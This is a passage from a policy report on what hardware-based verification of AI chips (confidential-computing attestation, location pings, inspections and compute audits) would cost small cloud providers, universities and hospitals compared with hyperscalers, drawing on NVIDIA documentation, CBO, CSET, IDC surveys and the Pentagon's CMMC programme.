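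Testing also takes time and equipment. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* has nine tests, most of which check that the system refuses to do something. In one, the operator starts an unapproved software image and confirms that it receives no key. A small owner has the skills for this but needs a server to test on, and a company with 50 servers would have to take one from paying customers. CENSUS's *Operationalizing Confidential Computing* adds certificate changes and revocations to the list of recurring work. CENSUS sells help with this work, so it has a reason to make the work look difficult, but NVIDIA's documents support most of its list.

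The work grows quickly when the servers aren't identical. If an owner has $s$ server models, $f$ firmware versions, $d$ driver versions and $g$ software images in use, the number of combinations could be as high as

$$N = s \times f \times d \times g.$$

If the company has one server model and everything is up to date, there is one combination of firmware, driver and image. Halfway through an update of all three, there could be eight (2 × 2 × 2), because each could be the old or the new version. With three server models there could be 24, or about one for every two of the company's servers. A hyperscaler may have far more combinations, but it can use each one on thousands of servers.

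The number of files from NVIDIA grows more slowly because the driver and the firmware have separate files. Two versions of each need four files in total, however the owner combines them. But NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* makes clear that validating one combination doesn't automatically cover another, so the company still has to test the combinations.

NVIDIA's reference values also cover only its own products. IETF notes from April 2025 show that NVIDIA's service has separate entries for drivers, GPU firmware, switches and network cards, and that one network card uses a different file format from everything else. The verifier needs other sources for the rest of the server. A security chip records how the server started up, and checking those records requires reference values for every combination of firmware, start-up software and settings. Unmitigated Risk's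 *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, a practitioner's blog post, says the infrastructure for this largely doesn't exist.

A small owner can best limit this work by buying identical servers and updating them together. That is realistic for a cloud company that buys 50 at once, but less so for a university that adds a server whenever it gets a grant.

### Servers that don't qualify

Many small organisations can't take even the first step with the hardware they have. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers isolated software containers, lists a few Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. It doesn't list the older A100, which many universities still use, or the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers. The DGX Spark contains a Blackwell GPU, but *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that the computer doesn't support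 confidential computing.

The server's processor must be supported as well as its GPU. The same NVIDIA list includes two generations of Intel processors, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, but not the earlier Sapphire Rapids, which NVIDIA used in its own DGX H100 servers. If the Malaysian company bought its H100s early, its servers may have unsupported processors, and replacing 50 servers to satisfy one hospital would make no sense.

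Vendors' lists don't always match. Lenovo has tested one of its eight-GPU servers with fifth-generation AMD processors and Ubuntu 25.04, a version of the Linux operating system. NVIDIA's container list includes only earlier AMD generations and specifies Ubuntu 25.10. The two lists cover somewhat different ways of isolating a workload, so they don't necessarily conflict, but someone at the company has to work out which applies.

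The lists also change often. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, supports versions such as 25.10 for only nine months. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a later version of the container software add Ubuntu 26.04, which has long-term support, and the HGX B300, a newer eight-GPU system. A configuration that a small owner gets working this year may therefore not be a sensible choice next year.

Even on supported servers, confidential mode can make the GPUs harder to share. NVIDIA's August 2025 software allowed a virtual machine on a Hopper server to have either one GPU or all eight (NVIDIA, 2025). A cloud company could therefore rent out one isolated H100 or a full server, but not two or four GPUs. Eight-GPU isolation worked only on air-cooled servers. At the time, Blackwell was limited to one GPU per virtual machine, but NVIDIA now supports up to eight on its HGX B200 and B300 systems, so Ansari's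 report is out of date on this point.

The hospital's 16 GPUs are still a problem because they are in two servers. NVIDIA's operations guide from late 2025 lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported (NVIDIA, 2025). This feature makes it much faster for servers to work on the same job by letting network cards move data straight to and from GPU memory. The hospital could easily run a separate copy of its model on each server, but training one model across both would probably be slow. The guide also lists Multi-Instance GPU, which splits a GPU among several users, as unsupported. A university that uses it to split four GPUs among 28 students would have to choose between sharing and isolation.

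### Dependence on NVIDIA, online and offline

A tenant that doesn't want to rely on NVIDIA's verification service can run NVIDIA's local verifier, which compares the measurements on the tenant's own machine. But NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA's online services. Intel's service doesn't independently verify the GPU either, because it normally forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and copies the result into its own report.

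The Fleet Intelligence agent is free, but NVIDIA's terms for confidential computing, last modified in September, require a paid licence for commercial use and allow free use only for developing a product (NVIDIA, 2026). A company with a paid licence would have to keep usage records for at least three years after its subscription ends and let NVIDIA or an independent auditor inspect them, normally no more than once a year. NVIDIA may also collect information that uniquely identifies each GPU. It's not obvious which licence a university would need to run medical research on its own servers, since this isn't clearly commercial use or product development.

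Under one of the terms, a cloud company may not stop its customers from using NVIDIA's attestation directly, so a small tenant such as the hospital can always check the GPUs itself instead of accepting the company's word.

When a check fails in error, a small operator has little influence over the fix. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may report a mismatched measurement, and says that Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Google can get NVIDIA's engineers to look at the problem. The Malaysian company may have to wait in a support queue, and the hospital would have no easy way to tell whether the mismatch was a bug or a sign of tampering.

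Sites without internet access also have a problem, because even the local verifier needs NVIDIA's online services. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of the reference values and certificate data on site. A small owner has to contact NVIDIA and sign an agreement to get it. With AMD processors, the owner can do more of the work itself. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a guide from the confidential-computing company Anjuna, explains how to download the certificates on a connected computer and carry them over. The owner also has to load AMD's list of revoked certificates in advance, and any such copy becomes less reliable as it ages.

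A hospital that runs its own offline servers may not need verification if only its staff use them, because it has no outsider to convince. The exception is when a developer has supplied an encrypted model and wants proof before releasing the key. If the Chip Security Act passes, an offline site abroad would probably need on-site audits or an accepted company statement to meet export controls, because a chip with no network connection can't respond to a landmark server.

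### The effect on performance

Encryption slows an AI server down mainly where data moves between the CPU and the GPU, and doesn't slow the GPU's own calculations. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs on the same NVIDIA B200 machine with confidential mode on and off. Turning it on made running a trained model about 1–3% slower with well-configured software, but 30–40% slower with standard software.

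For an owner of 400 B200s, a 1–3% loss equals losing 4 to 12 GPUs, and a 30–40% loss equals losing 120 to 160. The skill of the person who sets up the software could therefore matter far more than the hardware. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they benefit if readers conclude that it's fast only when experts set it up. But they compared runs on the same machine, which is a good design, and NVIDIA has also had to change inference software (the programs that run trained models) to reduce the loss.

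NVIDIA's own test used the newer B300 and a large language model, Qwen 3.5. Throughput, the amount of text each GPU produced per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss across the 14 settings was about 3.9%, so NVIDIA's headline claim of 98% performance describes a better-than-average case. With long prompts, the loss was at most 3.6%. With short prompts, it rose from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128. NVIDIA says that giving the GPU more work at a time should reduce the loss, but that clearly isn't the only factor. Asad and Grunseid identify encrypted traffic between GPUs as another.

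The company's H100s might lose a different amount of performance. In eight-GPU mode they don't encrypt the links between GPUs, which helps performance. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reviews earlier tests, one of which found that servers loaded new models faster and processed more requests without confidential mode. This difference matters most for a small cloud that often swaps customers' models in and out of a few GPUs. Isolating the hospital's work would reduce performance less if the hospital ran the same model all day.

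### How far the hospital can rely on the result

ANSSI is much more cautious than the vendors. It recommends turning on confidential virtual machines where they're available, as an extra layer of defence, but doesn't consider them secure enough against an administrator who deliberately targets the data. It also found that none of the main processor platforms for confidential computing had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. It advises customers who don't trust their cloud provider to find one they do trust, or to use dedicated hardware in a place they control.

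Confidential computing is supposed to let the hospital use a company it has never heard of. If ANSSI is right, the hospital should first ask whether it trusts the company, which will often favour an established hyperscaler over a small provider.

Many small tenants use a cloud provider's databases, key management and monitoring because they don't have the staff to run their own. ANSSI says that if these services handle the customer's data, the customer has to trust the provider anyway, and most of the benefit of verification is lost. A hospital that wants the full protection therefore has to run more of these services itself.

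Attestation also presumes that the site is physically secure, which small operators in shared data centres may not control.

ANSSI's October 2025 paper is mostly about processors, so newer products may have closed some of the gaps. Isolation still makes it harder for another customer on the same server, or a curious administrator, to see the data, and ANSSI considers it a net benefit in most cases. The agency asks providers to offer open-source firmware for their virtual machines and to adopt standard attestation protocols. A small cloud company could do both without designing hardware, but it would need someone who knows the field well.

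### A modest first step

An owner can adopt the technology in stages. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), published by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium and with a lead editor who works at NVIDIA, divides adoption into three levels. The first is moving an application from an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one, which doesn't require changing the application. The Malaysian company could offer this as soon as it had a supported server with the right settings, and the hospital would be protected from the company's administrators. But the hospital would have no proof of that protection, and the Consortium doesn't count this level as confidential computing because it lacks attestation.

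At the second level, a key service checks the attestation before releasing any keys, as in the procedure above. The check covers the hardware and the virtual machine, but not necessarily every program that later runs inside it. Someone with permission to log in could still change the software without affecting the measurements.

The third level closes that gap by also measuring the application and blocking remote logins. The Consortium thinks organisations should treat this level as the baseline. That seems unrealistic for small ones, at least at first. A team of two administrators who normally fix a broken server by logging in would lose their main tool, and restrictions on what the server logs would make it harder to find out what had gone wrong.

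A sensible trial would fall between the first two levels. The company could set up one confidential server, and the hospital could load it with invented patient records and run NVIDIA's attestation command by hand. NVIDIA's free development licence would probably cover this while the company was still developing the service. Within a few days, both would know whether the server qualifies, how much performance they lose and whether anyone on their staff can interpret a failed check. The hospital should move to the second level before using real records, so that a failed check automatically withholds the key.

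## Cost estimates and how they vary with the size of the operator

The main published cost figures for verification cover spending by chipmakers and the US government on location checks. The Malaysian company's spending must be estimated from rough assumptions. On those assumptions, a full-time verification specialist would be a serious expense for a company with 400 chips but a trivial one for a hyperscaler.

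### What chipmakers and the government would pay

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that ping-based checks would cost under $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. The paper assigns both the firmware and the network to chipmakers such as NVIDIA and AMD, and describes the cost as low compared with their profits.

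Avellar and Grunewald take both figures from IAPS's earlier report. But in that report's summary, IAPS expects a much lower total of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. Even the cheapest landmark network in Avellar and Grunewald's range would cost that much in five months. The lower figure may cover only a few landmarks near China, which would be enough to catch a lot of smuggling.

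Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, would come to only $12.50 per chip if the network served a million chips. If NVIDIA added that to its prices, the Malaysian company would pay $5,000 a year for its 400 chips, and a hyperscaler would pay the same amount per chip. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so neither buyer would notice much difference. The cost of the landmark servers therefore doesn't explain why small owners are at a disadvantage.

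Owners would still have work to do, because Avellar and Grunewald expect BIS to ask exporters or chip owners to start a check from time to time. They don't estimate the cost of these checks, and they assessed the burden on companies qualitatively, without modelling it.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would also cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each, to write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Their listed tasks don't include inspecting data centres, so if Commerce chose on-site audits, somebody else would probably have to pay for most of them.

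The Congressional Budget Office doesn't estimate what the security mechanisms would cost companies, because it doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates on the private sector, however much they cost. Its reason is that these exports already need a licence, with no presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security will approve it.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) looked at the duty to give the Commerce Department information on request, for firms that don't need a licence. It expects the total cost to stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate, because the firms would already have the information on hand. That assumption may be too optimistic for a two-person reseller because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, the general US record-keeping rules for exports don't require inventory logs.

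### What other checks would ask of a small owner

Before an on-site inspection, the Malaysian company would have to send in its export licence, end-use statement, list of serial numbers, rack map and delivery records, and name everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would then check a random sample of chips, test whether the machines work and check the labels for signs of tampering.

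Most of this work is the same for 400 chips as for 4,000. If two employees each spent three days on it, their time would cost about $5,500 at CBO's rate, or $14 per chip for an operator with 400 chips. A university lab with 16 chips would pay about $350 per chip. Auditors' fees could add a lot more, but operators can't budget for them yet because BIS has no system for accrediting private auditors.

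Video inspections would save inspectors a trip. In one version, the company installs fixed cameras, each in view of at least one other so that nobody can tamper with a camera unseen. A small company that rents space in a shared data centre would probably need the landlord's permission. It might also struggle to find the right equipment. Avellar and Grunewald identify one commercial camera that seems suitable, but couldn't confirm that it records location and time.

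In the other version, an employee walks around with a camera and follows the auditor's instructions, such as to open a particular server or hold up a code. This is much easier for a small company because it takes one person perhaps a day, or about $920 of staff time. But Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check as only moderately effective, partly because an operator could cheat with AI-generated video.

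Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns more highly. BIS would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. They don't expect this to be a significant burden, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year.

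That argument works better for large owners. At the same rate, the Malaysian company would replace fewer than two of its 400 chips a year, so it may have no spares and little practice at replacing them. If a chip was away for two weeks, the company would lose about $470 in rent at $2 per chip-hour and 70% use, or about $3,800 if the whole eight-GPU server had to stay off. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could lend replacement chips, which would solve most of this problem.

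Requests would also be rare. If BIS recalled one chip in a thousand each year, the company could expect about one request every two and a half years. A hyperscaler with 100,000 chips would get about 100 a year. Random returns are unusual in that the number of checks grows with the number of chips, so a small owner doesn't pay much more per chip than a large one unless it has trouble meeting the deadline.

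Compute audits would apply to cloud providers and would add up how much computation each customer had used. Twice a year, the provider would use its logs and billing records to calculate

$$\text{compute} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds in use} \times \text{number of chips}.$$

If each of the hospital's 16 H100s achieves $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second after allowing for utilisation, together they would do about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations in a month. The Malaysian company could write a program for this calculation once and use it for every customer. If the company doesn't measure utilisation, it could use a default value.

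Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting these audits to heavy users in high-risk countries. Many small clouds would have few such customers. But a customer could avoid an audit by splitting its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald also want providers to share information. Small clouds would then have to connect to a shared system even if they had nothing to report.

### Pings compared with physical inspections

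Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has compared the costs of different location checks. Jacob Feldgoise, who did the research with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, discussed the results with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026).

CSET's researchers first asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, which resemble random returns, did not meet the security criterion, so CSET is less confident in them than Avellar and Grunewald are.

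The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every simulated scenario.

Such a one-sided result suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on one doubtful number. But running a model 10 million times can't correct for what the model leaves out. In describing the simulation, Feldgoise doesn't give its inputs or specify whether the costs include chip owners' staff time. That matters to small owners, because a ping could be very cheap for BIS and still take an owner several days' work when it fails.

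CSET's measure also does not show differences between sites. A week of a BIS employee's time costs about $4,600 at CBO's rate. If an inspection takes a week, including travel and the report, it costs about $290 per chip at a site with 16 chips and $12 at a site with 400. At a site with 16,384 chips, it costs 28 cents per chip, provided the inspector checks only a sample. An agency that wanted to cover as many chips as possible would therefore visit large sites and rely on pings for small ones.

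Small owners might then see an inspector mostly after a failed ping. Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend physical inspections as a supplement to pings, especially for following up leads, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar order. Pings would often need follow-up because they are imprecise. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which isn't enough to tell nearby data centres apart. A small owner with a poor network connection could end up paying for both pings and inspections.

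### An illustrative cost per chip

Suppose, for illustration, that verification has a fixed compliance cost of $250,000 a year, however many chips an operator owns. An operator with 256 chips would pay about $977 per chip a year, and one with 16,384 chips would pay about $15.

To compare this with revenue, suppose the operator charges a price $p$ of $2 per chip-hour and rents out its chips for a share $u$ of the time, here 70%. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so each chip earns $12,264, and the share of revenue that goes on verification is

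$$\frac{F}{n \times 8{,}760 \times u \times p}.$$

The cost is about 8% of revenue for an operator with 256 chips and 0.12% for one with 16,384. An operator would need about 2,040 chips to keep the cost below 1% of revenue.

If verification takes one full-time specialist, CBO's figure of $240,000 for a BIS employee is a reasonable substitute for the assumed $250,000. Using it hardly changes the result for the operator with 256 chips, which would spend 7.6% of its revenue on the specialist. The Malaysian company would spend $600 per chip, or 4.9% of its revenue of about $4.9 million. If its profit was 10% of revenue, the specialist would cost almost half of it.

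An engineer in Kuala Lumpur would probably cost much less than a US federal employee. At $80,000, the company's share would fall to 1.6%. But if the rental price fell to $1 per chip-hour, every percentage here would double.

The cost wouldn't be completely fixed in practice, because large operators have more sites and more kinds of server. If the operator with 16,384 chips needed four times the budget, it would spend $1 million a year, or $61 per chip. That is still a sixteenth of what the operator with 256 chips would pay per chip.

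A university usually has no rental revenue, so the cost of a specialist is better compared with the price of its chips. Hiring one for 16 chips would cost $15,000 per chip each year. If each chip cost $30,000, two years of that expense would equal the purchase price. The university would probably give the work to an administrator who already has another job.

### If the vendor automates the check

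Most small operators wouldn't need a full-time specialist for location checks if the chipmaker did most of the work. Fleet Intelligence is free, so the main cost to the Malaysian company would be installing the software, keeping it running and dealing with failed checks. If this took 80 hours a year, it would cost around $9,200 at CBO's rate of about $115 an hour.

| Chips | Full-time specialist, per chip | Share of revenue | Automated check, per chip | Share of revenue |
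|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $15,000 | 122% | $577 | 4.7% |
| 256 | $938 | 7.6% | $36 | 0.29% |
| 400 | $600 | 4.9% | $23 | 0.19% |
| 16,384 | $15 | 0.12% | $0.56 | 0.005% |

The operator with 256 chips still pays 64 times as much per chip as the one with 16,384, but the difference hardly matters when the smaller operator pays $36 a year for a chip that earns over $12,000. Automation could therefore help small operators a great deal, even though they would still pay more per chip than large ones.

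The 80 hours are a guess, and failed checks could easily raise the figure. Chips at the same site usually share a network connection, so one bad route could make all 400 fail their checks at once. The company would have only one fault to find, but finding it would take about as long as at a much larger site. If checks failed as often as IAPS expects with the strictest distance limit, 80 hours might not be enough for the year.

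Automation also doesn't eliminate all the work. NVIDIA will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment to check that its products are still there. Voltgrid News notes that the company hasn't said when cloud providers must start using Fleet Intelligence, which chips the requirement covers or what happens to providers that refuse. A small operator can't yet tell whether it will need new hardware, which could cost far more than the staff time. Replacing 400 chips at $30,000 each would cost $12 million.

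Fleet Intelligence also wouldn't do the work the hospital needs, such as setting up isolated servers and approving new reference values. If the Malaysian company wanted to offer confidential computing, it might still need the specialist.

### If a small organisation rents verified chips

The hospital could avoid most of the fixed cost by renting chips from a provider that already has a specialist. Suppose it rents 16 chips all year at $2 per chip-hour, or about $280,000 in total. If the provider has 16,384 chips and spreads the specialist's cost over all the hours it sells, the hospital's share of that cost is about $335. If the hospital rents from the Malaysian company instead, its share is about $13,700, or nearly 5% of its bill.

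The Malaysian company might not be able to charge that much extra, because the hospital could go to the larger provider. The company would then have to accept a lower profit or stop offering verified chips. Renting works well for small tenants but could make things harder for small cloud providers.

The hospital would also have to spend about $11,000 more a year to get the same work done if its chips lost 3.9% of their throughput, the average loss in NVIDIA's B300 tests. With the large provider, that is more than 30 times the hospital's share of the specialist's cost. Whichever provider it chose, the hospital would also have to keep its own reference values up to date.

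### Costs without a published estimate

The largest missing cost may be delay. If the Malaysian company ordered another 400 chips and had to wait three extra months for a licence, it would postpone about $1.2 million of revenue, as much as the specialist would cost in five years. It would also postpone some of its other costs, but it might already be paying for the building and the electricity connection.

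Suppliers in the region are concerned about delays. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November export rules were time-consuming for honest customers who had already passed screening. He didn't yet know whether the rules would slow business.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the customer checks in those rules cost a small cloud provider, either. Avellar and Grunewald list the steps in a more thorough check for high-risk customers, including screening against several US government lists. They recommend automated services because the work takes so much time, but they don't give prices. Unlike most of the other work, the amount of checking depends on the number of customers. A cloud that rents 400 chips to 100 start-ups has far more checking to do than one that rents them all to a single developer.

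Wrongly failed checks could be expensive too. If a failed ping leads a supplier to suspend deliveries, a small company with one data centre could lose a customer before it has shown that its chips are where they should be, whereas a hyperscaler could move the customer to another site in the meantime. Estimating this cost would require data on how often checks fail for honest owners and how long it takes to clear them.

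Verification could also save money if it shortened the wait for chips. Rudometkin said his company would use Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval. If the Malaysian company got its 400 new chips one month earlier, it would bring forward about $409,000 of revenue, more than a specialist costs in a year. But BIS hasn't promised faster approval in return for verification, so the company can't count on getting that revenue earlier when it decides whether to hire a specialist.

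## What surveys and earlier security rules show about small organisations

The cost estimates so far assume that a small owner can find someone to do the work, and even larger organisations worry about that. In July 2025, the market-research firm IDC asked 600 IT managers what made confidential computing hard to adopt, and 75% named a lack of skilled staff. None of the 600 worked at a very small organisation, so evidence on those has to come from older security rules, mainly for US defence contractors and health providers.

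### A survey of confidential computing

In IDC's survey, 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production, 57% were piloting or testing it, 19% planned to deploy it within two years, and 6% had no plans (Bues, 2025, *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*). IDC counts the first two groups as already using the technology, for a total of 75%. That is a generous count, because a pilot could be a single server with made-up data.

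The Confidential Computing Consortium paid for the survey. The Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025) says the group brings together hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. These members benefit if adoption looks normal. One result also suggests that respondents agreed too readily. When IDC asked about DORA, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, 77% said it made them more likely to consider confidential computing, but only 165 of the 600 respondents were in EU countries and only 100 worked in finance.

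The overall figure also depends on the mix of industries in the sample. Half the respondents worked in finance, healthcare or government, which handle a lot of sensitive data. In finance, 37% used confidential computing in production, compared with 8% in the industries outside these three, so a sample with fewer respondents from finance would have given a lower overall figure. The healthcare figure was 29%, but with only 100 respondents, its margin of error would be about nine percentage points even if IDC had picked them at random.

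The survey's figures on obstacles are probably more reliable than its adoption figures, since the sponsor had less reason to exaggerate them. The most common obstacle was validating attestation, named by 84% of respondents. Just over three-quarters saw confidential computing as a niche technology with few proof points, 68% worried about lock-in to one cloud provider, and 62% named a lack of standards. Only 21% named slower performance, which fits the small slowdowns testers have measured with well-configured software.

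Only 16% of IDC's respondents named key management as a challenge. That is surprisingly low, given ANSSI's warning that an application can fail if it relies on a separate key service and that service goes down. Organisations that have only run a pilot may not have had to depend on such a service yet. IDC asked which challenges respondents saw, so an answer could reflect months of work or just something the respondent had read.

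IDC surveyed organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees and published the results by industry and country but not by size, so the results don't show whether an organisation with 600 employees has more trouble than one with 9,000. The Malaysian company, with revenue of about $4.9 million, would have been far too small to take part. IDC also didn't survey anyone in Malaysia or the other four countries where BIS now requires licences for advanced chips.

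The results are also mostly about tenants. IDC found that 71% of organisations deploy confidential computing in public clouds, where the provider sets up the servers and updates the firmware. The answers might reflect the problems of a large hospital, but they reveal much less about the work of a small cloud provider. IDC also didn't separate AI chips from ordinary processors.

In the survey, 75% of organisations with at least 500 employees see a skills gap, and smaller ones probably do too. But the survey can't show how much worse their gap is, or whether they avoid it by renting compute. IDC recommends third-party attestation services, along with the Consortium's own tools and training. Attestation services suit small tenants well, though the recommendation also benefits the companies that sell them.

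### Why both rigid and flexible rules can burden small firms

Some industries have had to prove their security to outsiders for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute RAND, compares US rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, federal cloud services, health data and payment cards. The study counts seven regimes but lists eight. The researchers chose regimes that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether firms can opt out. They also read the published literature and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

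The RAND study mainly looked for ways to secure the most advanced AI models, so small firms are a side issue. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the rules for classified information and defence contractors as significant barriers to entry. These firms often have no security team. After the first year, they also have to keep paying for upgrades, new security plans, assessments and training, and some avoid defence work altogether. The study's evidence comes from articles by a magazine and a law firm, and a paper by a local business task force. These are good sources for what small firms complain about, but they don't show how many firms the rules have kept out.

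The study is more useful for explaining why the obvious fixes don't work well. A rigid rule specifies exactly which protections a firm must have. One security manager told RAND that rigid rules for classified information were easier to understand and follow. A small firm also doesn't have to work out how much security is enough. But the required protection may not suit the site. RAND gives the example of a university building that houses dangerous chemicals. Requiring a fence or wall makes little sense on an open campus, where controlling access to the building would work better.

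A flexible rule would let the university do that, because it sets only the goal. But the university would have to assess its own weaknesses, write a security plan and persuade an auditor that the plan is good enough. Auditors judge these plans subjectively, and a small firm may have no one who can argue with them. It can end up paying for outside expertise under a flexible rule, while a rigid rule can make it buy equipment it doesn't need.

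The payment card industry has detailed security rules, but a business that can't follow one as written may use another method if it shows that the method achieves the same objective. A similar rule for AI chips could make pings the standard check and let an owner with a bad network connection ask for an inspection instead.

Attestation is a very rigid rule, because a measurement either matches a reference value or doesn't. A university that has modified its cluster's software can't pass by arguing that its version is just as secure. But deciding which results to accept takes judgement, as flexible rules do. The Malaysian company would mostly have to produce matching measurements, while the hospital would mostly have to decide which results to accept. A university that is both provider and tenant would have to do both.

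Regulators can also set stricter requirements where the risk is higher. The rules for chemical plants, for instance, covered only sites with certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. A quantity threshold is harder to apply to chip exports, because smugglers can split their orders. RAND doesn't identify a best regime, partly because there is too little public data on how secure the covered firms are.

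### What certification costs defence contractors

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a close parallel to hardware-based verification, because the Pentagon created it when it stopped relying on companies' own assurances. Since 2017, defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 federal security requirements, and most reported their own compliance. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the US think tank CSIS, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors in 2022 and found violations at all of them.

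CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, companies check themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and contractors with defence-related information need an assessment from an accredited private organisation every three years. Level 3 adds 24 more requirements, and government assessors carry out the assessment. The Pentagon began requiring self-assessments in November 2025 and planned to start requiring the outside assessments a year later, but it suspended that step on 13 July 2026.

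Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 suppliers, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026). The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimates far higher costs for these businesses than the Pentagon does.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, cheapest type of assessment (from GAO) | $4,042 | Assessment only |
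| Pentagon, small firm, outside Level 2 assessment (from CSIS) | About $102,000 | Assessment, preparation and staff time |
| Pentagon, most expensive type of assessment (from GAO) | $117,768 | Assessment only |
| SBA, small firm that may assess itself | Up to about $388,600 | Total cost of compliance |
| SBA, small firm that needs an outside assessment | Up to about $593,800 | Total cost of compliance |

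The Pentagon's figure for a small firm is close to the top of its range, so a large firm wouldn't pay much more in total. A firm with 20 employees would pay $5,100 per employee, while a firm with 2,000 would pay $59 per employee even at the highest figure. The cost per employee of a full-time verification specialist is similarly higher for small firms.

The assessor would receive only about $31,000 of the $102,000. The other $71,000 would mostly cover the firm's own preparation and participation. This suggests that a government could seriously underestimate the cost of an AI chip inspection if it counted only what it pays the inspectors. But the Malaysian company would need to prepare much less, because a chip inspector would ask for serial numbers and delivery records rather than evidence on 110 requirements.

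SBA's totals are higher because they cover more than the assessment. The Pentagon assumed that contractors already met the 110 requirements, so it left out new systems, security staff and repairs to weak networks. That's fair as an estimate of what CMMC adds, because the requirements have applied since 2017, but a small firm that has fallen behind has to pay for everything at once. CSIS points out that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of the audit with the larger cost of being secure.

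By SBA's figures, a firm that may assess itself has 65% of the costs of one that needs an outside assessor, so removing the auditor would leave most of the cost. SBA speaks for small businesses within the government, and its announcement gives maximum figures without explaining how it calculated them, so they shouldn't be read as typical costs. If the Malaysian company had to spend $593,800 every three years, that would be about 4% of its revenue, a little less than the full-time specialist would cost at a US federal salary.

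There's little public data on what firms have actually paid. One contractor told ExecutiveGov that a practice assessment for Level 2 cost $40,000, more than the Pentagon expected an assessor to charge for the official one. A firm that fails the official assessment has to pay for another. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification CMMC Program Small Business Impacts* (2026), an invitation to a March meeting, repeats the office's view that the Pentagon underestimated the costs. In it, the office also asks small firms what certification has cost them so far, so it was evidently still collecting this information.

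### Too few assessors

By December 2025, the programme had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. SBA expected the suspended step to affect more than 120,000 small businesses. Some of them could have assessed themselves, but suppose half needed an outside assessment every three years. Each organisation would have had to complete

$$\frac{60{,}000}{92 \times 3} \approx 217$$

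assessments a year, or about four a week, with an average of seven assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, quotes experts who think the Pentagon needs thousands of assessors to shorten waits and reduce fees.

There were early signs of the shortage. In an earlier report, GAO noted that the Pentagon had planned to try CMMC on up to 15 purchases in the 2021 fiscal year but hadn't yet included it in any, partly because certifying assessors took longer than expected. Five years later, GAO found that the Pentagon still hadn't documented what it would do if there weren't enough assessors. Officials suggested waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose.

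Large firms can usually cope with a queue for assessment by booking early and relying on income from existing contracts. A new firm can't win its first contract until it has been assessed. CSIS argues that this favours established contractors, especially as a newcomer may have to pay for systems, training and an assessment before its first award. A small cloud company would be in the same position if a developer wanted proof of working attestation before signing a contract.

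### Did small firms leave defence work?

SBA says that the pressures of CMMC caused many firms to leave defence work or consider leaving, but it gives no figure for either group. DefenseScoop, a news site, reported in July that the suspension followed government research suggesting that the policy would drive many businesses out in the future. It also reported a more cautious GAO finding from March, that the standards might be too difficult and costly for some small firms and could lead them to stop working with the Pentagon.

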